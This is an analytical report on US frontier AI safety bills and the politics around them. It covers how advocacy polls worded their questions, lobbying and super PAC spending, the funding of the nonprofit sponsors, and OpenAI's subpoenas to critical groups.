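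The charge fits some of Amodei's November proposals better than others. A limit on how fast the whole industry advances could keep the leading companies, including Anthropic, from being overtaken. But a wait before using a much stronger model would mostly slow the leaders, who are the ones with such models. Amodei also refused a shield against lawsuits and a broad ban on state rules, both of which a company trying to capture its regulator would want. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation exposed it to this accusation.

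Trump made nearly the opposite objection. In a September post that Solender describes, he asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and called the fear of AI taking over the world a hoax. A mild law could entrench the leading developers and a strict one could ruin them, but the same law is unlikely to do both.

People who want more regulation share some of Sacks's suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, criticised Trump for saying no regulation was needed, but also warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The coalition's first condition addresses that worry, because developers can suggest rules, as they did in every state, but cannot set the standards afterwards.

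### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act had not become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. The House then left for a six-week recess. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill had not passed the Senate. The Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune talks stalled in late September without producing a published bill. Anthropic's draft was still a company proposal, with a revision promised, and Amodei's principles were an outline.

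Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both houses, so Cruz will lose the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, which would normally go to Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat. In October she published six principles for governing frontier AI, which the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presented as a guide for Congress and the executive branch. They include a federal role in testing models, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), so the next Senate bill may be closer to what Klobuchar wanted than to what Cruz wanted.

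Trump could still veto a federal bill, and an override takes two-thirds of each house. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto anything Congress passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought Republicans might cooperate after seeing how inaction hurt them at the election. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expected the threat of a veto to favour a light-touch law. The administration has accepted voluntary measures, including federal reviews of new frontier models under a June 2026 executive order. To get Trump's signature, Democrats may have to offer him the preemption that the nonprofits have spent two years fighting.

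## What do polls paid for by advocates show?

Polls paid for by advocates show that most voters want safety rules for powerful AI, but these polls are poor evidence of support for any particular bill. Measured support for SB 1047 ranged from 28 to 78 percent over four months in 2024, mostly because pollsters described the bill differently.

### Seven polls on SB 1047

Supporters of the bill ran or commissioned six of the seven polls. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's sponsors, commissioned the first, and David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) summarises it. In September YouGov asked voters nationwide nearly the same question for another sponsor, Economic Security Project Action, whose *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) gives the full wording.

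The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, ran three polls of its own. It reported the first in its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) and the second in its *Poll*, and The American Prospect reported the third. The institute wrote a fourth poll with Dean Ball, a George Mason University researcher who opposed the bill, and published it as *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

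The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, promoted the remaining poll. The pollster published the questions and results in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024).

| Poll for | Dates in 2024 | Sample | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | 18–22 May | 800 likely California voters, by phone and online | 77% | Not reported |
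| AI Policy Institute | 9 July | 1,000 Californians, online | 59% | 20% |
| AI Policy Institute | 4–5 August | 1,000 California voters, online | 65% | 25% |
| California Chamber of Commerce | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely California voters, online | 28% | 46% |
| AI Policy Institute | August | Statewide | 70% | Not reported |
| Economic Security Project Action | 11–13 September | 1,136 registered US voters, online | 78% | 12% |
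| AI Policy Institute, with Ball | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely California voters, online | 62% | 25% |

Chance could explain some of the smaller differences. The institute's first two polls had margins of error of 5.2 and 4.9 points, so the margin for the difference between them is √(5.2² + 4.9²), or about 7 points, which is more than the rise from 59 to 65 percent. But the 49-point gap between the first poll and the Chamber's is about ten times the margin for those two polls.

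### Two descriptions of one bill

The table closely paraphrases the questions that produced this gap.

| | Center for AI Safety's poll | Chamber of Commerce's poll |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | California companies developing the next generation of the most powerful AI systems | Small start-ups |
| What the bill does | Requires safety tests before release, and reasonable safeguards if the tests show a risk of catastrophe | Creates a state agency to determine how companies can develop AI models |
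| Dangers mentioned | Disrupting the financial system, shutting down the power grid, creating biological weapons | None |
| Costs mentioned | None | Fines of possibly tens of millions of dollars; companies taking jobs and investment out of California |
| Enforcement | The attorney general could hold companies accountable if they fail to test or add safeguards | Start-ups pay if they don't carry out orders from state bureaucrats |

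The first question describes the bill's main duties fairly well but omits everything a company might object to, such as the new regulator and the penalty for perjury that were still in the bill in May 2024. Few people would oppose "reasonable safeguards" against biological weapons if they weren't told of any drawbacks.

The Chamber's question was also one-sided and misleading about who would pay, since the bill's $100 million training threshold excluded nearly every small start-up. A Chamber representative told The American Prospect that the question came directly from language in the bill. The bill still included a new regulator during the interviews, but no longer did when the Chamber promoted the result in Politico's California newsletter, just before the final floor votes.

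The order of the questions may have mattered too. Just before asking about the bill, Rosenblatt told respondents that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years, then asked how important it was for the state to lead the industry. People who have just said that leadership matters are more likely to object to a law that might drive companies away.

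The argument about companies leaving does not by itself explain the Chamber's result. The AI Policy Institute's July question included the same argument alongside the supporters' case, and found 59 percent in favour and 20 percent against. The Chamber's question gave no arguments for the bill.

The poll that Ball helped write is the best of the seven because each side could object to unfair wording. The question mentions audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general. It then gives the opponents' argument that the bill would concentrate power and harm open-source AI, and the supporters' argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Respondents supported the bill by 62 percent to 25.

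Its lead shrank as the same poll covered more of the dispute. Respondents agreed more with the supporters' arguments than the opponents' by 54 percent to 28. After hearing which politicians, companies and experts were on each side, they chose the supporters by 48 to 33. So support was real but fairly easy to weaken, and a long advertising campaign might have reduced it further.

### Easy agreement and missing answers

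People tend to agree with proposals that a pollster reads to them, especially on subjects they have not thought about. They usually agree less when the question mentions a drawback. Demand Progress, an advocacy group, reports a survey it paid for in *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025). In that survey, 79 percent of voters wanted companies to have to prove their systems safe before releasing them, but only 57 percent wanted more government oversight even if it slowed AI progress. The second question also mentioned government, so the drawback may not explain the whole drop.

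Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored California's bill on independent verification, has tried to deal with this problem. Fathom writes in its *New Poll* that standard polls tend to find "easy agreement on abstract principles". For its *AI Governance*, respondents rated twenty principles, rated them again with downsides attached, and then had to choose between principles that might conflict. The pollsters on SB 1047 could have used the same method to ask how many lost jobs, or how much of a slowdown in progress, people would accept.

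Leaving out a "not sure" option can also make support look stronger. The Economic Security Project Action poll asked only whether Governor Newsom should sign or reject the bill, and 80 percent said he should sign it. The AI Policy Institute's July poll allowed "not sure" and found 52 percent for signing, 14 percent for a veto and 34 percent unsure. Among people who gave an opinion, 79 percent favoured signing. One poll covered the country and the other only California, but the missing option probably explains most of the difference between 52 and 80 percent.

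In March 2026 the Siena Research Institute (2026) found that 30 percent of New Yorkers, and 62 percent of those aged 65 and over, were not very or not at all familiar with AI. People who barely know the technology are unlikely to have firm views on a bill to regulate the most powerful models, so their answers to a poll depend heavily on the description they have just heard.

Most of these polls also relied on people who answer surveys online. Pollsters weight such samples to match the population's age, education, race or past vote, but people who join survey panels may still differ from everyone else in their interest in technology. The usual margin of error doesn't account for this, as YouGov acknowledges in a note on its method. David Binder Research drew its respondents from the voter file and telephoned some of them, which reduces the problem but doesn't correct the bias from a one-sided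 question.

Finally, voters may support a bill without caring much about it. In David Binder Research's poll, 61 percent called AI safety rules a "very important" priority for California, but respondents did not have to rank them against other priorities. In the AI Policy Institute's July poll, 47 percent said a legislator's support for SB 1047 would make no difference to their vote. The institute acknowledges that AI matters less to voters than other political issues.

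### From New York to Congress

Supporters of New York's RAISE Act often cited a poll in which 84 percent of voters supported the bill. Eight percent opposed it. The results appear in *NEW POLL* (Shelter, 2025), an article by the head of Beacon Research, which interviewed 1,002 registered voters online in May 2025. Shelter's description of the bill closely follows the one the Center for AI Safety had used in California. In his description, companies would have to test for catastrophic risks and add reasonable safeguards, or the attorney general would hold them accountable. He mentions no costs or objections.

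Some of Shelter's figures are hard to reconcile. He reports 90 percent support among white voters, 97 percent among Black voters and 79 percent among Hispanic voters. Most of the state's voters are white, so total support should be higher than the reported 84 percent unless the remaining voters were much less supportive. The article appeared as sponsored content three days before the legislature passed the bill, and does not say who paid for it or for the poll. Transformer later repeated the 84 percent figure without naming the pollster.

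SB 53 seems to have passed without a published poll on the bill itself. The advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 1,400 Californian adults in spring 2025. Its report, *How Californians Feel About AI* (2025), found that 70 percent wanted strong laws to make AI fair and thought voluntary rules did not go far enough. But respondents worried most about harms that SB 53 does not address. Sixty-four percent were concerned about deepfakes and 58 percent about privacy, compared with 34 percent about AI taking control of nuclear weapons. The 70 percent figure is therefore better evidence of support for laws on privacy or discrimination than for a law on catastrophic risk.

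Fathom (2025) interviewed 2,036 Americans about independent verification in August and September 2025. According to Kalkar and colleagues, 67 percent had a positive impression of the idea and 70 percent called it an important first step. Most respondents probably knew little about verification organisations, and "independent" is an appealing word. The survey's questions about trust are more informative. Fifty-six percent trusted independent experts to govern AI and 50 percent trusted technology companies, but only 35 percent trusted the federal government to do it well.

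In Illinois, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project said his group's polling found that 90 percent of people opposed exempting AI companies from liability (Capitol Fax, *It's just a bill*, 2026). The group has not published the wording of the question. As Wisor described it, the question did not mention that SB 3444's exemption excludes developers that acted recklessly.

Developers have also started paying for polls. Anthropic sponsored one in Massachusetts, where legislators were considering similar rules. MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models to mitigate risks* (2026) found that 75 percent of 1,264 registered voters supported the proposed rules and 13 percent opposed them. Each of nine specific measures had at least 77 percent support, and the average was 85 percent. GBH (2026) reported the average as 56 percent, which may be the share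 who "strongly" supported the measures.

The nine measures in the poll include incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection and fines of up to $1 million, much as in SB 53. They do not include outside audits, liability for harm or a ban on releasing dangerous models, so the poll can't show whether voters wanted more than California law already requires of Anthropic. Anthropic's support for regulation may have affected the choice of questions as much as a trade group's opposition would.

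The majority was smaller when MassINC Polling Group asked respondents to choose between positions instead of asking whether they supported a proposal. Fifty-nine percent wanted the government to oversee companies whose models create serious risks, while 23 percent thought companies should be responsible for safety without government interference.

Advocates also used polls in the dispute over federal preemption:

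- In May 2025 an Echelon Insights poll of 1,022 voters asked about a ban on state AI laws. According to Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, 70 percent agreed that Congress should not impose one because it could weaken online protections for children. The wording supplied a reason to oppose the ban.
- In May 2026 Public Policy Polling surveyed the districts of the two lead sponsors of the federal draft, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reports that 56 percent of 866 likely voters in Obernolte's district and 63 percent of 637 in Trahan's opposed weakening state laws on catastrophic risk. Trahan would have said that she was replacing those laws with a national standard, so the word "weakening" assumes the critics are right.
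- AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. Majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation, and 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

### Does the support survive a change of sponsor?

Independent surveys also find broad support for safety rules. In a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll cited by Kalkar and colleagues, nine in ten Americans supported guardrails for AI, and 86 percent would require developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI development. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development, while two in ten wanted to move fast to stay ahead of countries such as China. The Fox News question and the Quinnipiac question on safety standards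 both mentioned a downside of caution, and neither organisation was campaigning for one of these bills.

Political scientists who ran their own national poll in April 2025 likewise found that most Americans wanted AI regulated and that the concern crossed party lines, according to Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. But Siena Research Institute's *NY Split on Pros and Cons of AI* found New Yorkers almost evenly divided on AI itself, with 43 percent saying its disadvantages were too great and 37 percent disagreeing. Many people who see benefits in AI evidently want rules for it too.

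Support is weaker for particular regulators. Quinnipiac found 86 percent support for "independent" standards, while Demand Progress found only 57 percent support for more government oversight at a similar cost. In July 2024, 74 percent of Californians supported SB 1047's safety measures, but only 53 percent supported the new state office that would have enforced them. Fox News also found little agreement on who should regulate AI.

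Voters' preference between state and federal rules depends on whether they are asked to suppose that Congress won't act. The Chamber's poll asked which level of government was best placed to act, and 51 percent chose the federal government while 25 percent chose the states. The poll that Ball helped word asked what California should do if Congress did not act, and 47 percent wanted the state to lead while 34 percent wanted to leave the matter to the federal government. These answers are compatible, since someone can prefer a federal law and still want a state law until Congress passes one.

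### Did the polls move anyone?

Campaigners clearly thought polls were useful. When the Assembly passed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's office said polling had repeatedly shown "overwhelming, bipartisan support". Three weeks later, Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) urged Newsom to sign the bill. The 80% figure came from a question with no "not sure" option. Anthropic's Massachusetts poll came out on 20 July 2026, three days before the planned Senate debate.

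There is much less evidence that lawmakers changed their decisions because of a poll. On 4 and 5 August 2024 the AI Policy Institute tested several changes that Anthropic wanted in SB 1047:

| Issue | What most respondents wanted | Wiener's August amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | Before any harm (69%), not only afterwards (17%) | Fines only after harm or when it was imminent |
| Frontier Model Division | Keep it (56%), not remove it (16%) | Removed |
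| Published safety protocols | No redactions (51%), not allow them (25%) | Redactions allowed |
| Whistleblowers | Broad protection (69%), not narrow (17%) | Broad protection kept |

Wiener went against the majority on three of the four issues. The enforcement question oversimplified Anthropic's position, because the company would have let the state act before harm occurred in some cases. Even so, a senator following this poll would not have made these amendments. The legislators, governor and developers whose support he wanted did not have to accept the public's preferences on details.

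The Chamber's poll did not stop the legislature from passing the bill either. In Congress, Obernolte and Trahan went ahead with the FRONTIER Act seven weeks after the Tech Oversight Project published its polls of their districts. The act was narrower than their June draft, but nobody has shown that the polls were the reason it was narrowed.

OpenAI's reversal in Illinois is harder to interpret. About a month after Wisor publicised his 90 percent figure, the company told senators that it did not support the liability protection in SB 3444, according to *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). OpenAI may have learned from the poll that the provision was unpopular, but it would have learned that anyway from the heavy criticism of the bill.

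Officials rarely cite polls when explaining their decisions on AI safety bills. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection based its case for SB 53 on the governor's expert panel. Governor Newsom did not give public opinion as a reason for vetoing SB 1047. His announcement that he had signed SB 53, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), listed public trust among the things the law would help build. Politicians may still read polls privately, and they have good reason not to admit that a poll decided their vote.

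The veto of SB 1047 shows that majority support in polls was not enough to get the bill signed, but it doesn't show that Newsom ignored voters. He could have doubted the sponsors' polls, or noticed that a third of Californians had no view on what he should do. He could also have believed the polls but concluded that few people would vote on the issue, while investors and companies would remember his decision. In New York, Governor Hochul replaced the text of the RAISE Act despite a reported 84 percent support for the bill. The pollster had described it only in general terms, so she could sign a much weaker version and still say she had given voters an AI safety law.

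## Who pays for each side, and are the nonprofits independent?

Technology companies and investors spend far more on lobbying than the nonprofits that sponsored the frontier AI bills. Election spending is closer to even, because Anthropic employees and undisclosed donors have funded political committees that favour regulation. Nobody has shown that a developer funds any of these nonprofits. But a major donor to one nonprofit's sister charity was an early investor in Anthropic, and the nonprofits' lobbying arms can keep their donors' names private.

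### Lobbying totals

The table lists some reported totals. The California figures come from Piedmont Exedra's *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026), and the companies' Washington figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Lapowsky reports the New York total. The figures for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund come from Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* and are less reliable, because the wiki's check could not verify the 2025 figure.

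| Organisation | Where | Reported spending |
|---|---|---|
| Google | California | $10 million in 2024; over $3.5 million in 2025 |
| OpenAI | California | Almost $140,000 in 2024; over $155,000 in 2025 |
| Anthropic | California | Over $200,000 in 2025 |
| American Innovators Network | New York | Over $300,000 in 2025 |
| Meta | Washington | $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026 |
| Google | Washington | $2.9 million in the first quarter of 2026 |
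| Anthropic | Washington | $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025; $1.6 million a year later |
| OpenAI | Washington | $560,000 in the first quarter of 2025; $1 million a year later |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Washington | $490,000 in 2024; $420,000 in 2025 |

These totals cover many bills. Google spent part of its $10 million in 2024 on defeating a bill to fund journalism, so its lower spending in 2025 doesn't show that it cared less about AI bills. The San Francisco Public Press wrote that Anthropic spent $200,000 to influence SB 53, but lobbying filings don't break down a company's spending by bill.

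Adding up the totals can also count the same money twice. Google paid $7 million to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that later lobbied on SB 53. According to CalMatters, Google must report such a payment when it pays, and the association must report the money when it spends it on lobbying.

Even so, the companies spend far more than the sponsors. In three months, Meta spent about 17 times as much on federal lobbying as the Action Fund reportedly spent in all of 2025, and Anthropic spent almost four times the Action Fund's total. Anthropic had spent $210,000 in 2023, its first year of federal lobbying, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*.

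Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that lobbyists in Washington earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that 91 of the 100 clients with the most AI lobbyists were companies or their trade groups. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most, with 91 lobbyists, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. But many of these clients were hospitals, banks, media companies and manufacturers, whose lobbyists may never have worked on a frontier safety bill, so the $130 million does not measure opposition to such bills.

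### Two election networks

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It has to name its donors, but a donor can be a 501(c)(4) nonprofit that keeps its own donors private. Two networks of super PACs, Leading the Future and Public First, have fought over AI regulation since 2025. Each has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

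Leading the Future wants light federal rules that override state laws. It launched in August 2025, reportedly with about $100 million, though NOTUS found that it raised $50.3 million that year. By the end of March 2026 it had raised $75.5 million in total, almost all from four people, according to Transformer's *Leading the Future* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of them, but OpenAI itself is not a listed donor.

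Public First wants stronger safeguards, and its funding is harder to trace. Its central organisation, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4) that said in June 2026 it had raised more than $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic had given $20 million of this. In July, Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million and said the group could not use either donation to influence an election.

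| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $12.5 million each | Anthropic, $40 million, not for elections; Anthropic employees, over $3 million |
| Spent on candidates | $37.3 million | $26.4 million |
| Spent on Alex Bores | $8.2 million against | $15 million for |
| Nonprofit that need not name its donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |

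The spending figures for Leading the Future come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. Those for Public First combine the totals for its Democratic and Republican arms, from Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026).

Anthropic's restriction on its donations matters less than it seems, because if the company's money pays for Public First Action's public education work, the group can spend more of its other donations on elections. About three quarters of the Democratic arm's money came from Public First Action, so voters can't learn who originally donated that share.

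Anthropic's employees also gave money that the network could use in elections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the network's lead committee, and five colleagues gave another $2.2 million, according to Transformer's *Public First* (2026). A University of California employee gave $500,000 and a Google DeepMind employee $250,000. The committee raised $4.91 million in all and passed $4.05 million to the Democratic arm. Donors outside Anthropic gave only $1.76 million of the total, so at least $2.29 million of the money it passed on must have come from Anthropic's staff.

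Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats both networks as the work of one industry. It counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors before the midterm elections, and argues that such sums drown out ordinary voters. People with a financial stake in AI do pay for both networks, but the networks take opposite positions on state laws, so their combined total is of little use in judging which way the money pushed Congress.

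Meta put $65 million into two super PACs of its own that support technology-friendly candidates for state office, according to AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026). An anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), had found only $1.9 million of spending by Meta's committees by 22 June, but legislators could still see how much Meta had available to use against them.

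### The race against Alex Bores

Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran for Congress in Manhattan in 2026. Leading the Future made him its first named target. The group said it supported regulating AI but wanted Congress to take the lead, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). Bores warned that the attacks would deter other legislators from regulating the industry.

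Public First's Democratic arm then spent almost twice as much to support Bores. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, pledged another $3.5 million, which probably explains why some reports put the spending for Bores at $19 million rather than $15 million. One of his opponents, Jack Schlossberg, told him he was in the middle of "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic", according to Fortune (2026). Bores replied that the race had begun with AI donors pledging $10 million to stop him because of his safety law.

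He lost the Democratic primary on 23 June by about 5,000 votes, according to The Information. The winner, Micah Lasher, had promised to pursue the same agenda on AI. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Lasher also had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, New York's former mayor, and that observers had expected him to win. Even if Leading the Future's spending decided the race, it did not defeat the policies the group opposed. Public First spent more than Leading the Future, but its candidate lost.

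Adam Kovacevich, the founder of Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wants them to expect attacks if they regulate AI without the industry's input, and Public First wants them to expect help. The Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously while Leading the Future was attacking Bores. This is only limited evidence that the attacks don't deter legislators, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the bill, so its supporters had little reason to fear either network.

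After the primary, the networks became more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores, but put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general election races. The most Leading the Future spent on a November race was $4.8 million supporting a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

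### Who funds the sponsors?

The Center for AI Safety's best-documented large donor is Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), a grantmaker financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its grants database lists more than $10 million for the Center in 2022 and 2023. The money went to the Center, a research charity, not to the Action Fund, which did the lobbying, but the Center's research and reputation helped the Action Fund's campaign.

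The other sponsors have partly different backers. Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, contributed to a youth-group fund that supported Encode. Economic Security California Action is part of Economic Security Project Action, according to InfluenceWatch. Chris Hughes, another Facebook co-founder, helped start the latter's parent project to campaign for a guaranteed income. Astral Codex Ten, whose writer belongs to the AI safety movement, describes Economic Security California Action as an ordinary progressive nonprofit from outside that movement.

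The Future of Life Institute supported SB 1047 but did not sponsor it. Most of its wealth came from cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave it in 2021. Elon Musk had given it $10 million in 2015.

Some of these donors have ties to Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led the company's first funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested in that round. Moskovitz has said that he moved his stake into a nonprofit vehicle, so he should not profit from it personally. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. These ties give critics a reason to look closely at what the nonprofits ask for, but a donor investing in Anthropic does not mean that Anthropic pays a sponsor.

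In December 2025 the San Francisco Public Press made the stronger claim that some safety organisations were "directly funded by AI firms". It then quoted Encode's Sunny Gandhi defending narrower whistleblower protection, so a reader could easily conclude that Encode was one of them. The newspaper named no organisation and gave no evidence. Anthropic has funded Public First Action, but its first donation came two months after the article, and the group sponsored neither Californian bill. The claim is therefore unproven for all four sponsors, and it is hard to disprove while their lobbying arms keep donors' names private.

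### Dan Hendrycks's company

The clearest conflict of interest among the sponsors involved Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. He had co-founded Gray Swan AI, which sells tools for testing and protecting AI models. SB 1047's testing and audit rules might have brought the company customers. Opponents of the bill pointed this out in July 2024, and Hendrycks gave up his shares that month but stayed on as an unpaid adviser.

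Astral Codex Ten values the shares at about $20 million, calls the critics "trolls", and presents Hendrycks's decision to give up the shares as proof that he is incorruptible. The critics' question was fair, whatever their motives, because a person who could profit from a bill should disclose the interest or give it up, and Hendrycks gave up his shares after the Senate had already passed SB 1047. But giving up that much money is good evidence that he did not support the bill to get rich, and he was worried about AI risk before he founded the company.

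Hendrycks advised xAI for a symbolic one-dollar salary and no shares. Astral Codex Ten guesses that he deserves much of the credit for Musk's endorsement of the bill. If so, his connection to xAI helped a sponsor win over a developer. It could also have given xAI an informal way to influence the sponsor.

### A donor network or a favoured developer?

Critics make two charges against these groups. One is that a few rich donors pay for many organisations, which then look like a broad movement. This is partly true, and people also move between the groups, as Nathan Calvin did from the Action Fund to Encode. When several groups sign the same letter, legislators should not count each signature as a separate judgment. But the unions, artists and consumer groups that joined the campaigns, as well as Economic Security California Action, had their own members and worries about AI.

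The other charge is that the groups serve Anthropic. Citation Needed's *Public First* mentions critics who suspect the company of promoting policies that would benefit its business. The state laws, for instance, cost it little because it already did most of what they require. Personal connections add to the suspicion. Brad Carson, who runs Public First's Democratic arm, also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation. That group published the September 2026 letter to Senate leaders that three of the sponsors signed.

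The best reply to the charge that these groups are fronts for Anthropic is that they have repeatedly asked for stricter rules than the company wanted. They did so over early enforcement in SB 1047, and again in the September letter, which set conditions on government standards and state law that Anthropic's leaked draft bill did not meet.

Encode's defence of the narrower whistleblower protection in SB 53 is less reassuring. Encode may have been judging what the governor would sign, but a group funded by developers might have said the same thing, so we can't tell from this case whether Encode was independent.

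The opponents' independence deserves the same scrutiny. Leading the Future gave $5 million to its affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, according to NOTUS. Build American AI says its campaigns express broad public support for the industry. The American Innovators Network speaks for start-ups but has backing from Andreessen Horowitz.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, while legislators were finishing SB 53, a sheriff's deputy served Calvin at his home with a subpoena from OpenAI for his messages about the bill, among other things. OpenAI sent the subpoena as part of its lawsuit with Elon Musk, who was trying to stop the company from changing its nonprofit structure.

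Calvin described the episode on X in October, after Newsom had signed the bill. He accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics and to suggest that Musk was behind them. He said that Musk did not fund Encode and that Encode had refused to hand over documents. OpenAI had also sent subpoenas to other critical nonprofits, including the Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said the company wanted to know which journalists, congressional offices and former employees the group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring.

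OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered that Encode had involved itself in the case. In December 2024, Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's request for an order blocking the restructuring. Kwon said OpenAI wanted to understand why Encode had done this and who was paying for it, and that subpoenas are a normal part of a lawsuit.

His answer justifies only some of the questions. A company can reasonably ask whether its opponent in court is funding an organisation that files a brief on his side. Messages about SB 53 are much harder to connect to the case, because the bill did not deal with OpenAI's corporate structure. OpenAI also had a weaker reason to question groups that had never joined the lawsuit. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so might put his career at risk.

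The subpoenas could have harmed the nonprofits even if OpenAI did not intend to intimidate anyone. A large company can easily pay lawyers to argue about documents, while a group with a few employees has to take time and money from its other work. OpenAI has not produced public evidence that Musk paid for Encode's campaign on SB 53.

### What the money explains

Donations help explain how small nonprofits could campaign on so many bills. Without donors, the sponsors could not have hired lawyers and lobbyists or commissioned polls. Five years after its founding, Encode had a general counsel and vice-presidents for policy and political affairs. But the sponsors' budgets don't explain why they won votes, because their opponents had much more money.

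Google spent $10 million in California in 2024, but the legislature still passed SB 1047. In New York, NetChoice and the American Innovators Network lobbied against the RAISE Act, but both houses passed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025).

The timing rules out some explanations that depend on election money. New York's legislators had removed the audits from their bill by June 2025, two months before Leading the Future existed. The group was only weeks old when California's legislators narrowed SB 53, and trade groups had already asked for many of those changes in July. Kovacevich thinks the state bills led to the super PACs because investors were reacting to Anthropic's support for regulation.

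Money may have mattered more once a bill reached the governor, because opponents who had lost in the legislature then needed to persuade only one person. Senator Andrew Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that he felt "a lot of pressure from the VC [venture capital] community" while he negotiated the RAISE Act's amendments with Governor Hochul. The Tech Oversight Project (2025) called the signing a victory over "big-money opposition", but by then Hochul had got most of the milder text of California's law into the bill.

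Money could explain that sequence, but both sides had raised money for Hochul. The size of a campaign is also a poor guide to which changes it won. In 2025, Anthropic spent a small fraction of what Google spent on lobbying in California, yet it worked directly with Wiener's office on SB 53.

Comparing "industry" money with "nonprofit" money works even less well after 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic supported an Illinois law, but a simple count of company spending would put them on the losing side.
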